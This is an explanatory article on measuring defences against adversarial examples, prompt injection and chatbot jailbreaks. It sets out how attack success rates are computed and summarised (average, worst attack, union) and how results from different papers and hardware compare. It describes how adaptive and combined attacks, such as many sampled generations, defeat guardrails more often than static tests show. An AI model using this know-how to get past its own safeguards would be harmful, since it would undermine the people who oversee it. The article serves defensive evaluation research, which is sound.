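# Reporting Evaluations of Defences Against Adversarial Attacks: Averaging Across Attack Types and Comparing Results Across Hardware and Software

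## What a defence paper measures

In machine-learning security, an attack is an attempt to make a model produce an output that its operator does not want. A defence is any measure meant to stop such attempts, such as special training or a filter on the model's inputs or outputs. Researchers who propose a defence usually publish test results showing the share of attacks that still succeed, the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks by mistake, and the time or computing power it uses. Other people use these figures to choose between defences. How far they can rely on the figures depends partly on how the researchers combined results from different kinds of attack, and partly on the hardware and software they used.

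### Two attacks and two defences

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has designed to make a model err. In the best-known attack on an image classifier (a model that assigns a label to a picture), described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by an amount too small for a person to see, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that the change need not be invisible.

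Goodfellow and colleagues also tried an early defence, now called adversarial training, in which they trained a network on altered images as well as ordinary ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an undefended network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, and the adversarially trained one mislabelled 17.9%. Image papers often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of images that the model labels correctly under attack. Here, adversarial training raised it from 10.6% to 82.1%.

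Reported rates can differ in their denominator as well as their direction. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that many papers count an attack as a success only if the model had labelled the image correctly beforehand, while others drop that condition. A model might label 90 of 100 clean images correctly, but only 45 of those 90 under attack. If the other ten stay wrong, its robust accuracy is 45% and its error rate under attack is 55%. But the attack succeeded on 45 of the 90 images the model had labelled correctly, a success rate of 50%.

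The usual attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, defines as an attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that uses additional models to check both what users type and what the company's chatbot, Claude, writes back, and to block material on subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

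Anthropic's classifiers are a guardrail, a defence outside the model that checks its inputs, internal signals or outputs and can block them. Adversarial training is a defence but not a guardrail, because it changes the model itself. According to *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails for chatbots, an attacker must get the exchange past the guardrail and still get a harmful answer from the model.

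Both conditions matter, because a model with safety training refuses many attacks unaided. One guardrail in the tests, Perplexity Filter, blocks text whose wording is statistically improbable. Averaged over nine attacks, it let 95.8% of the prompts through, but only 23.9% of the attacks succeeded. Without the filter, 23.7% succeeded against the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The filter therefore added no protection on average, which readers could not tell from the 23.9% alone.

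### What the attacker may do

No defence stops every attacker, since somebody with access to the server could rewrite the model. A paper therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

In image work, the limit on the attacker is often a single number, such as the largest permitted change to any pixel. Systems that act on a user's behalf need a longer description of the limits. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns programs that browse the web for someone, the attacker may alter a pop-up and the look of the pages they control, but not the user's task, the program's model or prompt, or the defence. An attack that breaks such limits doesn't refute the paper's claim, though it may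 still be worth knowing about. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, on the old security principle that a design will not stay secret.

That assumption separates static from adaptive attacks. A static attack is a set of inputs that the tester runs unchanged against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the tester adjusts the inputs to each defence, often after seeing how it responds.

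Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Several defences with low success rates for static attacks had rates of up to 50.0% for adaptive ones. The exact size of that gap is uncertain. The static tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive tests only 40, a subset that the paper labels "vulnerable", so some of the gap may come from the choice of cases. Also, 20 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. There is stronger evidence for the direction of the gap. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* cites one earlier study whose adaptive attacks got past 12 defences and another whose attacks got past all eight that it tried. Carlini and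 colleagues wrote in 2019 that a test against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility".

They also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues obtained their 17.9% error rate on MNIST. They recommend checking that attacks built against another model succeed less often than attacks built against the defended model. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test, images built against the undefended network fooled the defended one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 17.9% for images built against the defended network. The 82.1% is therefore robust accuracy against one weak attack, and a stronger attack would probably lower it.

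### Successes, mistakes and costs

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieved. For a test with $n$ goals, let $s_i$ be 1 if the attack on goal $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

The value of each $s_i$ is set by a judge, which is a person, a rule or a model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judging an attack on an image classifier only takes a comparison of two labels, but judging one on a chatbot requires a subjective assessment of a piece of writing. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 for how harmful and detailed it was, and they counted only a 5 as a success. If they had also counted 4s, every ASR in their table would have stayed the same or risen, even though the chatbot's answers were unchanged.

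Judges also make errors. After its automated tests, Anthropic ran a public challenge to jailbreak the guarded system and used a version of Claude as the grader. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one of the eight questions. On review, Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. This share is small, but it would matter more in a test with an ASR near zero.

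The challenge also shows why readers need to check what a percentage is a share of. Of the 339 participants who got past at least one question, four (1.2%) got detailed answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across all the questions. That 1.2% is a share of participants, so it should not be compared with the 4.4% from the automated test, which is a share of prompts.

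A guardrail that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero, so an ASR means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the defence wrongly blocks. In image papers, accuracy on unattacked images serves much the same purpose. The false positive rate depends on which harmless requests are in the test. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on 805 everyday instructions and, separately, on 1,000 benign prompts that look toxic. The highest false positive rate for any guardrail was 8.3% on the everyday instructions and 22.1% on the toxic-looking prompts.

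Overhead is the extra time, memory or computation that a defence adds to an undefended system.

### The results table

The example table below shows these figures together, using invented numbers. Each attack column gives the ASR for one attack type, meaning a family of attacks that share a method.

| Defence | Optimised text (100 prompts) | Translated requests (300 prompts) | Multi-turn conversation (100 prompts) | Average | False positives | Added delay |
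|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% | – | – |
| A | 2% | 4% | 60% | 22% | 3% | 0.05 s |
| B | 20% | 22% | 24% | 22% | 1% | 0.40 s |

The "average" column puts A and B level at 22%, although A nearly eliminates two attack types and does little about the third, while B is mediocre against all three. They tie because the column gives each attack type equal weight. If each of the 500 prompts had equal weight instead, A would be at 14.8% and B still at 22%. A reader who cared only about each defence's worst result would prefer B. These three summaries of the same nine cells are all defensible, but they rank the defences differently.

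Published tables are larger but have the same layout. Wang and colleagues list 13 guardrail versions against nine attacks, with an average at the end of each row, and show false positives and delay in separate charts. Each average combines results from some attacks that use fixed prompts and three that adapt to each guardrail.

The other difficulty is comparing results from different papers. Suppose a second paper reports a defence C with an average of 18% and an added delay of 0.10 seconds, measured on a different graphics processor (GPU) and with a different inference engine, the software that runs a trained model to produce outputs. The delays alone can't show whether C is slower than A, because a faster machine shortens them. Whether the equipment also affects the 18% needs checking, even though it may seem that an attack either works or doesn't, whatever the machine. Wang and colleagues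 name their equipment (NVIDIA H800 GPUs and version 2.6.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library), so a reader knows what would have to match. Vassilev and colleagues call results from papers in the field "routinely incomparable" because the papers differ in their assumptions and methods.

### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

A reader who doubts the 0.05 seconds in A's row might ask the authors to run their test again on the same machine. If they get the same answer, the result is repeatable, which ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines as researchers being able to reliably repeat their own computation. ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, publishes many computing conferences and journals and awards badges to papers whose results have held up. Repeatability rules out a fluke, but the result could still differ on another machine.

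An outside team could instead run the authors' code and prompts on its own equipment. For a question about hardware, this is the useful plain sense of "reproducing" a result, but it doesn't fit ACM's terms well. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the same experimental set-up, which for computational work means using the authors' own artifacts (their code, data and scripts). It calls a result "replicated" when a different team obtains it with a different set-up and with artifacts it developed completely independently. A team that runs the authors' code on a different GPU falls between the two, because it has the authors' artifacts but not their set-up. ACM swapped the two words in 2020, so older papers that follow its terminology use them the other way round.

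Reviewers tend to reproduce results on equipment close to the original. *Available Badges*, sysartifacts' guide for reviewers of computer-systems papers, asks them to reproduce the main results on the "same (or comparable)" set-up. cTuning (2020), a group that organises such reviews, asks authors to show their software working on a different platform, but as a test of whether other people can reuse it. A "reproduced" badge is therefore weak evidence that a delay or a success rate would hold on different hardware.

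Reproducing a result doesn't require identical numbers. The superseded first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* asks for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and says that differences should not change a paper's main claims. If a paper claims that A is faster than B, a second team that measured 0.07 seconds for A and 0.45 for B would confirm the claim, but a team that found B faster would not.

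Comparing the published numbers of two papers is weaker than any of these because it involves no new tests, so differences between the original tests are mixed up with the difference between the defences. Even a single company's figures can have this problem. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a successor to the 2025 system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop", and adds roughly 1% to the computation required, where the original added 23.7%. The 87% compares 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, in a sample of conversations from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 0.05% is a refusal rate over a month of traffic to the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1% refers to traffic on another model, Claude Opus 4.0.

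The new system very probably needs much less compute, since a light check handles most conversations and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper behind the announcement, provides better evidence. It reports that the system uses one fortieth of the compute of a baseline classifier from the same project.

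## Average, worst attack and union as summaries of many attacks

The average, which was the same for defences A and B in the example table, is one of several ways to combine results from different attacks.

### Five summaries and a list

Suppose a tester runs $k$ attacks against one defence and gives attack $j$ a set of $n_j$ prompts. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attack $j$ succeeds on its prompt $i$ and 0 if it fails, so that the attack's success rate is $r_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i s_{ij}$. The per-attack average is the plain mean of these rates, while the pooled average divides all the successes by all the attempts:

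$$\text{per-attack average} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j, \qquad \text{pooled average} = \frac{\sum_j n_j r_j}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

The pooled average and the average of the per-attack results are equal when every attack has the same number of prompts. Otherwise the pooled average gives the most weight to the attack with the most prompts, which may just be the one whose prompts were easiest to produce.

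Someone who knows which attacks to expect can choose weights to match. With weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, the weighted average is $\sum_j w_j r_j$. In the example table, A has a lower weighted average than B when multi-turn conversations make up less than a third of the expected attacks, and a higher one when they make up more. A and B tie on the per-attack average because it gives multi-turn conversations a weight of exactly one third.

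The worst-attack rate is $\max_j r_j$, the highest rate in the row. The union rate needs a more demanding test, in which the tester runs every attack on the same $n$ prompts. (For a chatbot, "the same prompt" means the same underlying request, since each attack words it differently.) It is the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeds:

$$\text{union rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}.$$

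To compute the worst-attack rate, the tester averages over prompts and then takes the maximum over attacks. The union rate uses the same two operations in the reverse order.

An author can also print the full list of rates without a summary. Readers who know the prompt counts can then work out every summary above except the union rate.

An author who reports any of these summaries has to say what it was computed over. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 68.3% over eight attacks and three models, under one of its scoring procedures. Adding a row for the same requests with no attack applied lowers the average to 62.1%, which is also correct but is no longer an average over attacks alone.

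### The order of the summaries

When all the attacks share the same prompts, the summaries always come in the same order:

$$\text{average} \;\le\; \text{worst attack} \;\le\; \text{union} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_j r_j\Big).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. A mean can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. This is true for any choice of weights, so it covers the weighted average too (and the pooled average, which on shared prompts equals the per-attack average).
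2. Every prompt on which the worst attack succeeds also counts towards the union, so the union rate is at least as high as the worst-attack rate.
3. A prompt that falls to three attacks adds three to the total number of successes but only one to the union. The union therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates, and as a share of prompts it can't exceed 1.

The union equals the worst-attack rate if the strongest attack succeeds on every prompt where any other attack does. It equals the sum of the attacks' rates if no more than one attack succeeds on any prompt. Robust accuracy counts the defence's successes, so the order of the average, worst-attack and union figures is reversed.

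These limits can be too wide to show which defence has the lower union. Suppose the three attacks on A and B had all used the same set of requests. A's rates of 2%, 4% and 60% would put its union between 60% and 66%, while B's rates of 20%, 22% and 24% would put its union between 24% and 66%. B's union would probably be lower than A's, but the published rates don't rule out its being higher.

The missing information is which prompts each attack succeeds on. If the attacks succeeded independently, the union would be $1-\prod_j(1-r_j)$, or 62.4% for A and 52.6% for B. But there is no particular reason to expect independence. Some prompts may be easy for every attack, which lowers the union towards the worst-attack rate, while attacks that exploit different weaknesses raise it.

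Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that papers which give rates for several versions of an attack typically leave out the overlap between prompts, so readers can't calculate the union. They also argue that a team that has already run several attacks can report the union without running more tests, because it has the outputs it needs. This is right for attacks that share prompts, but a team that gave each attack its own prompts, as in the example table, would have to run more tests.

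### Where the union came from

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a short technical report on the CleverHans software library for attacking and testing classifiers, argued against the simpler summaries. He first considered a "many attack table", which lists error rates without an overall figure. In his invented example, the error rate is 1% with no attack and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. An attacker who knows about the third attack succeeds almost every time, and Goodfellow concluded that one successful attack shows the defence has failed. A reader of the table might still conclude that the defence does well, because it does well against two of the three attacks, and the mean error rate under attack, 37.7%, also looks tolerable.

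Adding a column for the maximum turns this into a "worst attack table", and the 99% is then hard to miss. Goodfellow thought this a clear improvement, but still the wrong format for arguing that a defence works. He gave an example with two images and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Image 2 | correct | fooled | fooled |
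| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The worst-attack rate is 50%, yet an attacker with both methods can fool the model on every image. The gap can be much wider. If there are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, and attack $i$ fools the model only on image $i$, then the worst-attack rate is $1/n$, while the union is 100%. With 100 images and 100 attacks, a paper could report a worst case of 1% for a model that an attacker with all 100 attacks can fool on every image.

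Goodfellow's remedy was attack bundling, in which the tester runs every attack on every image, keeps the most effective one for each image, and reports the result as if it came from a single stronger attack. He described the principle as common in computer security. He also noted that a bundled rate is only a lower bound on the true worst case, because an untried attack may succeed where the others failed.

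Carlini and colleagues made this a rule in their 2019 guide. For each example, testers should check whether any attack succeeds, and then average over the examples, rather than averaging each attack's results over the examples and picking the worst attack. One advantage is that each defence gets a single number, which replaces inconclusive statements such as "A is more robust against attack X and B against attack Y".

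The rule applies only if both defences have the same threat model. Carlini and colleagues say it isn't meaningful to compare a defence built for attackers who may change every pixel slightly with one built for attackers who may change a few pixels a lot. A union over both kinds of attack would penalise each defence for some attacks that its designers never claimed it would stop.

Other researchers avoided the limit by making the union itself the threat model. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) defined an average error and a union error over several kinds of change to an image, and called the average "not the most appropriate from a security perspective". For example, they trained a digit classifier only against slight changes to pixels, then tested it against those changes and against small rotations and shifts. Its average accuracy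 was 45.8%, but its accuracy against the union was 0.2%, because it resisted the pixel changes well but hardly ever resisted the rotations and shifts.

Even a carefully designed defence can produce uneven results like this. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple two-class problem, no classifier can do well against two particular kinds of change at once. Any classifier's average error over the two is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

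In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained image classifiers against the union more directly, by picking the most damaging of three kinds of change at each step of building a training attack. They compared this with simpler methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table restates their accuracies as error rates under attack and adds the average of the three rates they give for each model.

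| Training | Average | Worst type | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one kind of change only | 54.5% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| On the strongest of three attacks for each image | 51.3% | 60.6% | 65.1% |
| On all three attacks for each image | 46.2% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| On the most damaging change at each step | 44.9% | 52.0% | 53.0% |

The four models rank in the same order on all three summaries, but the margins differ. The last two models are 1.3 points apart on the average and 6.4 on the union, so a reader who saw only the averages might call them equal.

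*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) brings several summaries into one framework. It defines an expected error for a defender who knows how often each attack will occur, a maximum error over all the attacks, and a list of individual errors, each with its own acceptable limit. The maximum error is a worst-attack rate, but Tramèr and Boneh use "max" for what is here called the union, so readers need to check the formula to see which is meant.

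Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. They scored each result as a percentage of the accuracy reached by a reference model trained specifically against that attack. The highest average score was 67.76 and the highest worst-case score was 3.30, achieved by different models. The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score.

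The 3.30 figure needs careful interpretation because it depends only on the hardest of 180 attacks, and no model had trained on all of them. A more worrying result came from a separate experiment, in which longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of one attack type. A team that used the average to decide when to stop training would have lowered its model's worst-case score.

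### How far the union exceeds the other figures

In the table of CIFAR-10 results, the union is only 0.8 to 4.5 points above the worst type, a smaller gap than the one between the worst type and the average. Carlini and colleagues prefer the per-example rule but also say that the worst attack often comes very close to it in practice. When Goodfellow bundled two versions of one attack with random noise, the bundle was only slightly stronger than its strongest member. Tramèr and Boneh found that, for most images, their models trained against several kinds of change resisted either all of them or none.

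Results for language models look different. Maple and colleagues tested three versions of one jailbreak on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 harmful requests. The versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. They also ran another jailbreak against Llama-3.1-8B in 36 settings. Its mean success rate was 2.7%, the best setting reached 17%, and the union was 43%. Some of the increase from single results to the union may come from the extra attempts rather than from differences between the versions.

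*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found an even wider gap for models that accept both images and text. Without a defence, the mean attack success rate was 26.7% and the union was 89%. Under the most effective defence in the same comparison, the mean fell to 10.8%, but the union only fell to 68%. The defence therefore reduced the mean by about 60% and the union by about 24%. Against guardrails alone, the best single attack accounted for only 53–73% of the union.

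*Blind, Not Weak* also reports that the mean understates the union by a larger factor as the defence improves, rising from 3.3 to 6.8. This is likely to happen in general, because attacks that succeed less often are less likely to succeed on the same inputs. If nine independent attacks each succeed half the time, their union is 99.8%, about twice the average. If a defence cuts each attack's success rate to 5%, the union is 37%, more than seven times the average.

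The difference between images and chatbots probably comes from how varied the attacks are. Many image attacks search for a damaging change in much the same way, so they succeed on the same images. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Jailbreaks use a wider range of tricks. If that explanation is right, the worst-attack rate approximates the union reasonably well when the attacks are similar, but poorly when a paper has deliberately covered several attack types.

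### Which attacker each summary describes

Each summary is the success rate of a particular attacker. The table gives the figures for the invented defences A and B. The union row is again calculated as if the attacks had used the same requests.

| Summary | Attacker | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-attack average | Picks one of the tested attacks at random, all equally likely | 22% | 22% |
| Pooled average | Picks at random, in proportion to the tester's prompt counts | 14.8% | 22% |
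| Weighted average | Picks at random from a known mix (here 80% translated requests and 10% each of the others) | 9.4% | 22% |
| Worst-attack rate | Commits to the one method that works best overall | 60% | 24% |
| Union rate | Tries every method on each target | 60–66% | 24–66% |

It is hard to think of a real attacker who matches the pooled average, because the prompt counts reflect which prompts the tester had available.

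The case for using the union in security claims rests on three premises, each open to dispute: attackers choose their methods, they can see whether a method has worked, and they have the resources to try another if it hasn't. If all three hold, an attacker succeeds against a target whenever any of the attacks would work on it, which is what the union measures.

#### Attackers choose

Goodfellow wrote that attackers will choose the most effective attack, not a random one from a long list. An operator might object that many people who attack a public chatbot just copy attacks that are already circulating. To forecast how many attacks will succeed next month, the operator needs an average weighted by how often people send each attack. Dai and colleagues' expected error covers this situation.

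However, the mix of attacks depends on the defence. If the operator installs A, people whose translated requests stop working have a reason to switch to long conversations, and once those exceed a third of the mix, A does worse than B. A weighted average is therefore a reasonable forecast for a short period, or for attackers who don't adapt. It also suits harms that add up, such as spam, better than harms where a single successful attack is a disaster.

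Maple and colleagues would keep the worst-attack rate in papers, but they don't think it is enough, because an attacker can use different methods on different targets. They consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that the worst-attack rate is enough because it shows what the best available method can do. Even someone who accepts that attackers choose their methods could raise this objection.

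#### Attackers can see what worked

Goodfellow raised the main objections to this premise himself. Some attackers have no access to the model before they attack it, so they can't find out which attack works on which image. They could still test their attacks on substitute models and use whichever attack fools the most of them. This improves their odds without guaranteeing success, so the union overstates what they can do. This objection doesn't apply to attackers who can send inputs to the real model and see its outputs.

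Randomised defences cause another difficulty, because an input that worked when the attacker tested it may fail when the attacker uses it. Goodfellow answered that attackers can run each candidate input several times and keep the most reliable one. Carlini and colleagues similarly tell testers to build their attacks over many draws of the defence's randomness.

People who attack chatbots often don't rehearse. They want the answer itself, and one lucky answer is enough, so randomness can help anyone who can ask again. But the union is probably too high for requests for technical instructions, because the attacker may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, while the judge in a test may know what a correct answer looks like.

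#### Attackers can afford to try again

A service may ban accounts that seem to be trying one attack after another. Goodfellow replied that attackers with their own copy of the model can test attacks in private and send only the one that worked. This reply holds for models whose weights anyone can download, but not for a company that keeps both its model and its guardrail on its own servers, unless new accounts are cheap. Goodfellow also granted, without offering a reply, that an attacker who doesn't know the input in advance and has little time may be unable to try many attacks even with a perfect copy.

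The average is still the wrong summary when an attacker has limited retries. An attacker who can make $b$ attempts on each target, and can't tell beforehand which method suits which target, does best by using the $b$ attacks with the greatest combined coverage. This gives the worst-attack rate with one attempt and the union with $k$ attempts. Bans and time limits determine where the relevant figure falls between those two, and the average is below both.

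The union is the right summary for a downloadable model, and for a public chatbot where accounts are cheap and attackers can easily tell when they have succeeded. For a closed service with effective bans, the union is an upper limit on what an attacker using the tested methods could do, and the worst-attack rate may be closer to the attacker's actual success rate. An average is defensible only with evidence about the mix of attacks and some reason to think that mix will last.

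#### Attackers who do more than the union allows

Carlini and colleagues would test against an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as it takes to find the best attack. Even the union understates how often that adversary would succeed.

One reason is that attackers can combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh's best digit classifier kept 83.8% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either pixel changes or rotations for each image, but only 62.6% when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. The drop is not always this large. Mixing two kinds of pixel change on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

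Attackers can also choose their targets. The union takes the worst case over attacks, but it is still an average over prompts or images, and the easiest ones to attack may be far easier than the rest. Jung and Szyller (2026) tried to measure this in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They gave false labels to 1% of a model's training images, chosen as likely weak points, and trained the model with a standard defence. They then checked how often a small change to these "canary" images would make the model switch to the true label.

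For one form of adversarial training, the success rate was 36.82% in an ordinary test and 91.10% among the canaries whose false labels the model had learned. Two other defences had similar ordinary rates (35.49% and 38.65%), but their canary rates were 88.59% and 64.29%. The defences therefore differed more in the audit than in the ordinary test.

The 91.10% doesn't estimate how often attackers would succeed on the weakest ordinary images, because the auditors interfered with the training data, which their threat model doesn't allow an attacker to do. Pushing a mislabelled image back to its true label may also be easier than pushing a correctly labelled one away from it. The audit does support Jung and Szyller's more modest point that an average robust accuracy gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

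### Noise in the highest rate and in zeros

If a tester adds attacks and keeps the existing results, the worst-attack rate and the union rate can rise but not fall. A team that tests thoroughly will therefore tend to report worse figures than one that doesn't, so comparing two defences on either measure requires testing both against the same list of attacks.

The worst-attack rate also tends to overstate the worst attack's true success rate, because the highest of several measured rates is likely to be high partly by chance. Suppose nine attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester runs each on 100 prompts. If the results are independent, the highest of the nine observed rates will average about 14.6%. A reader who took that figure at face value would overestimate the worst attack's success rate by almost half, and might look for a special weakness that doesn't exist.

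The per-attack average is much steadier. Its standard error in this example is one percentage point, compared with three for a single attack. This is the best statistical argument for averages, but a tester could also reduce the bias in the highest observed rate by using more prompts. With 1,000 prompts per attack, that rate would average about 11.4%. Using half of the prompts to find the worst attack and the other half to measure it would remove the bias.

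The union doesn't have this bias. For a fixed list of attacks, either at least one attack succeeds on a given prompt or none does, so the union rate is an ordinary proportion with an ordinary margin of error. In the example, the true union rate is 61.3%, and the observed rate will also average 61.3%, with a standard error of about five points. Although the 14.6% can be criticised as too high, it is also far below the success rate a persistent attacker would achieve.

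However, the union is more sensitive than the average to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, nine attacks that never work would have an average success rate of 1% and, if the mistakes are independent, a union of about 8.6%. For a strong defence, such mistakes could make up much of the reported union, so it is worth having people check the prompts that the judge counted as broken by only one attack.

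Low rates have their own difficulty. A cell that reads 0% invites the reader to think that the attack never works, but with a true rate of $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if an attack never succeeds in 100 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. If nine attacks each score zero on 100 separate prompts, the average is based on 900 trials and its upper bound is about 0.33%. The bound on the worst attack is still about 3%, because all the remaining risk could lie with one attack that had only 100 trials.

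Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests in which people or programs try to draw harmful outputs from a model. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate. If the true rate were 1%, a test of that size would find none only 0.5% of the time, so such a result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 59.4%, and reducing it to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that tests of the usual size provide information about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

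As Kaur says, the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. Applying it correctly is harder because the trials must be roughly independent. Test sets often contain families of similar prompts written from one template, and a defence that blocks one prompt in a family is likely to block the others. If each family has ten prompts and the correlation within families is 0.1, Kaur's correction treats 100 prompts as about 53 independent ones.

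Adaptive attacks reduce the count much further. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. By that reasoning, a paper that reports no successes after one long adaptive campaign can't use the 3% bound.

A success rate of zero is also weak evidence for a defence if the attack rarely succeeds without it. Kaur recommends measuring how often a test procedure succeeds against a model that is known to be unsafe. Defence papers usually report something close to this in the row for the undefended model. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time without the defence and never in 100 attempts with it, the defence clearly had an effect. If the attack succeeds only 2% of the time without the defence, there is a 13% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts even when the defence does nothing.

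## When two success rates measure the same thing

Attack success rates can be meaningfully averaged only if they measure the same thing, and two percentages may not. One column of a results table may show how often an attack works on the first attempt, and the next how often another attack works at least once in fifty attempts. The mean of the two is the success rate of an unusual attacker who chooses at random, with equal probability, between trying the first attack once and trying the second fifty times. The same problem can arise when comparing figures from two papers.

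### Two conditions for a comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical trial to explain the problem. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. These percentages accurately describe the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about patients outside it, and the percentages only estimate survival rates in that wider population. Each of those rates is an estimand, the quantity that someone is trying to learn from a measured number.

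Now suppose the 65% referred to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make the rates comparable, because the two estimands differ. Chouldechova and colleagues think no reasonable medical study would include this mistake, but they found an equivalent one in well-known papers on jailbreaks.

They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. Comparing a two-year rate with a three-year rate fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its estimand. A trial that recorded some living patients as dead would fail this condition.

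For an attack on a chatbot, the estimand is a probability:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(R, P) = 1\,\big].$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about, and $R$ is the model's response under attack. The function $s$ equals 1 if the response truly meets the criteria for success. A test can only approximate these, using a few hundred prompts for $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge for $s$. The estimand also depends on what the attacker may do and on how the tester combines several attempts at one request, so two papers with the same prompts and judge can estimate different quantities.

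### One attempt or 392

The main case Chouldechova and colleagues discuss comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who developed a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. They tested it and an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their jailbreak and 0.31 for GCG.

For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 model settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge found that response harmful. GCG got one response per request. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests with at least one harmful response among 392, while GCG's 0.31 is the share for which a single response was harmful.

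If each response to a request is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful response in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this gives

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

An attack that works once in a hundred attempts would score 1% by the rule used for GCG and 98% by the rule used for Generation Exploitation. One that works once in a thousand attempts would still score 32% by the second rule. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 candidate texts GCG produced during its search and counted a success if any of them worked. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from the published figures.

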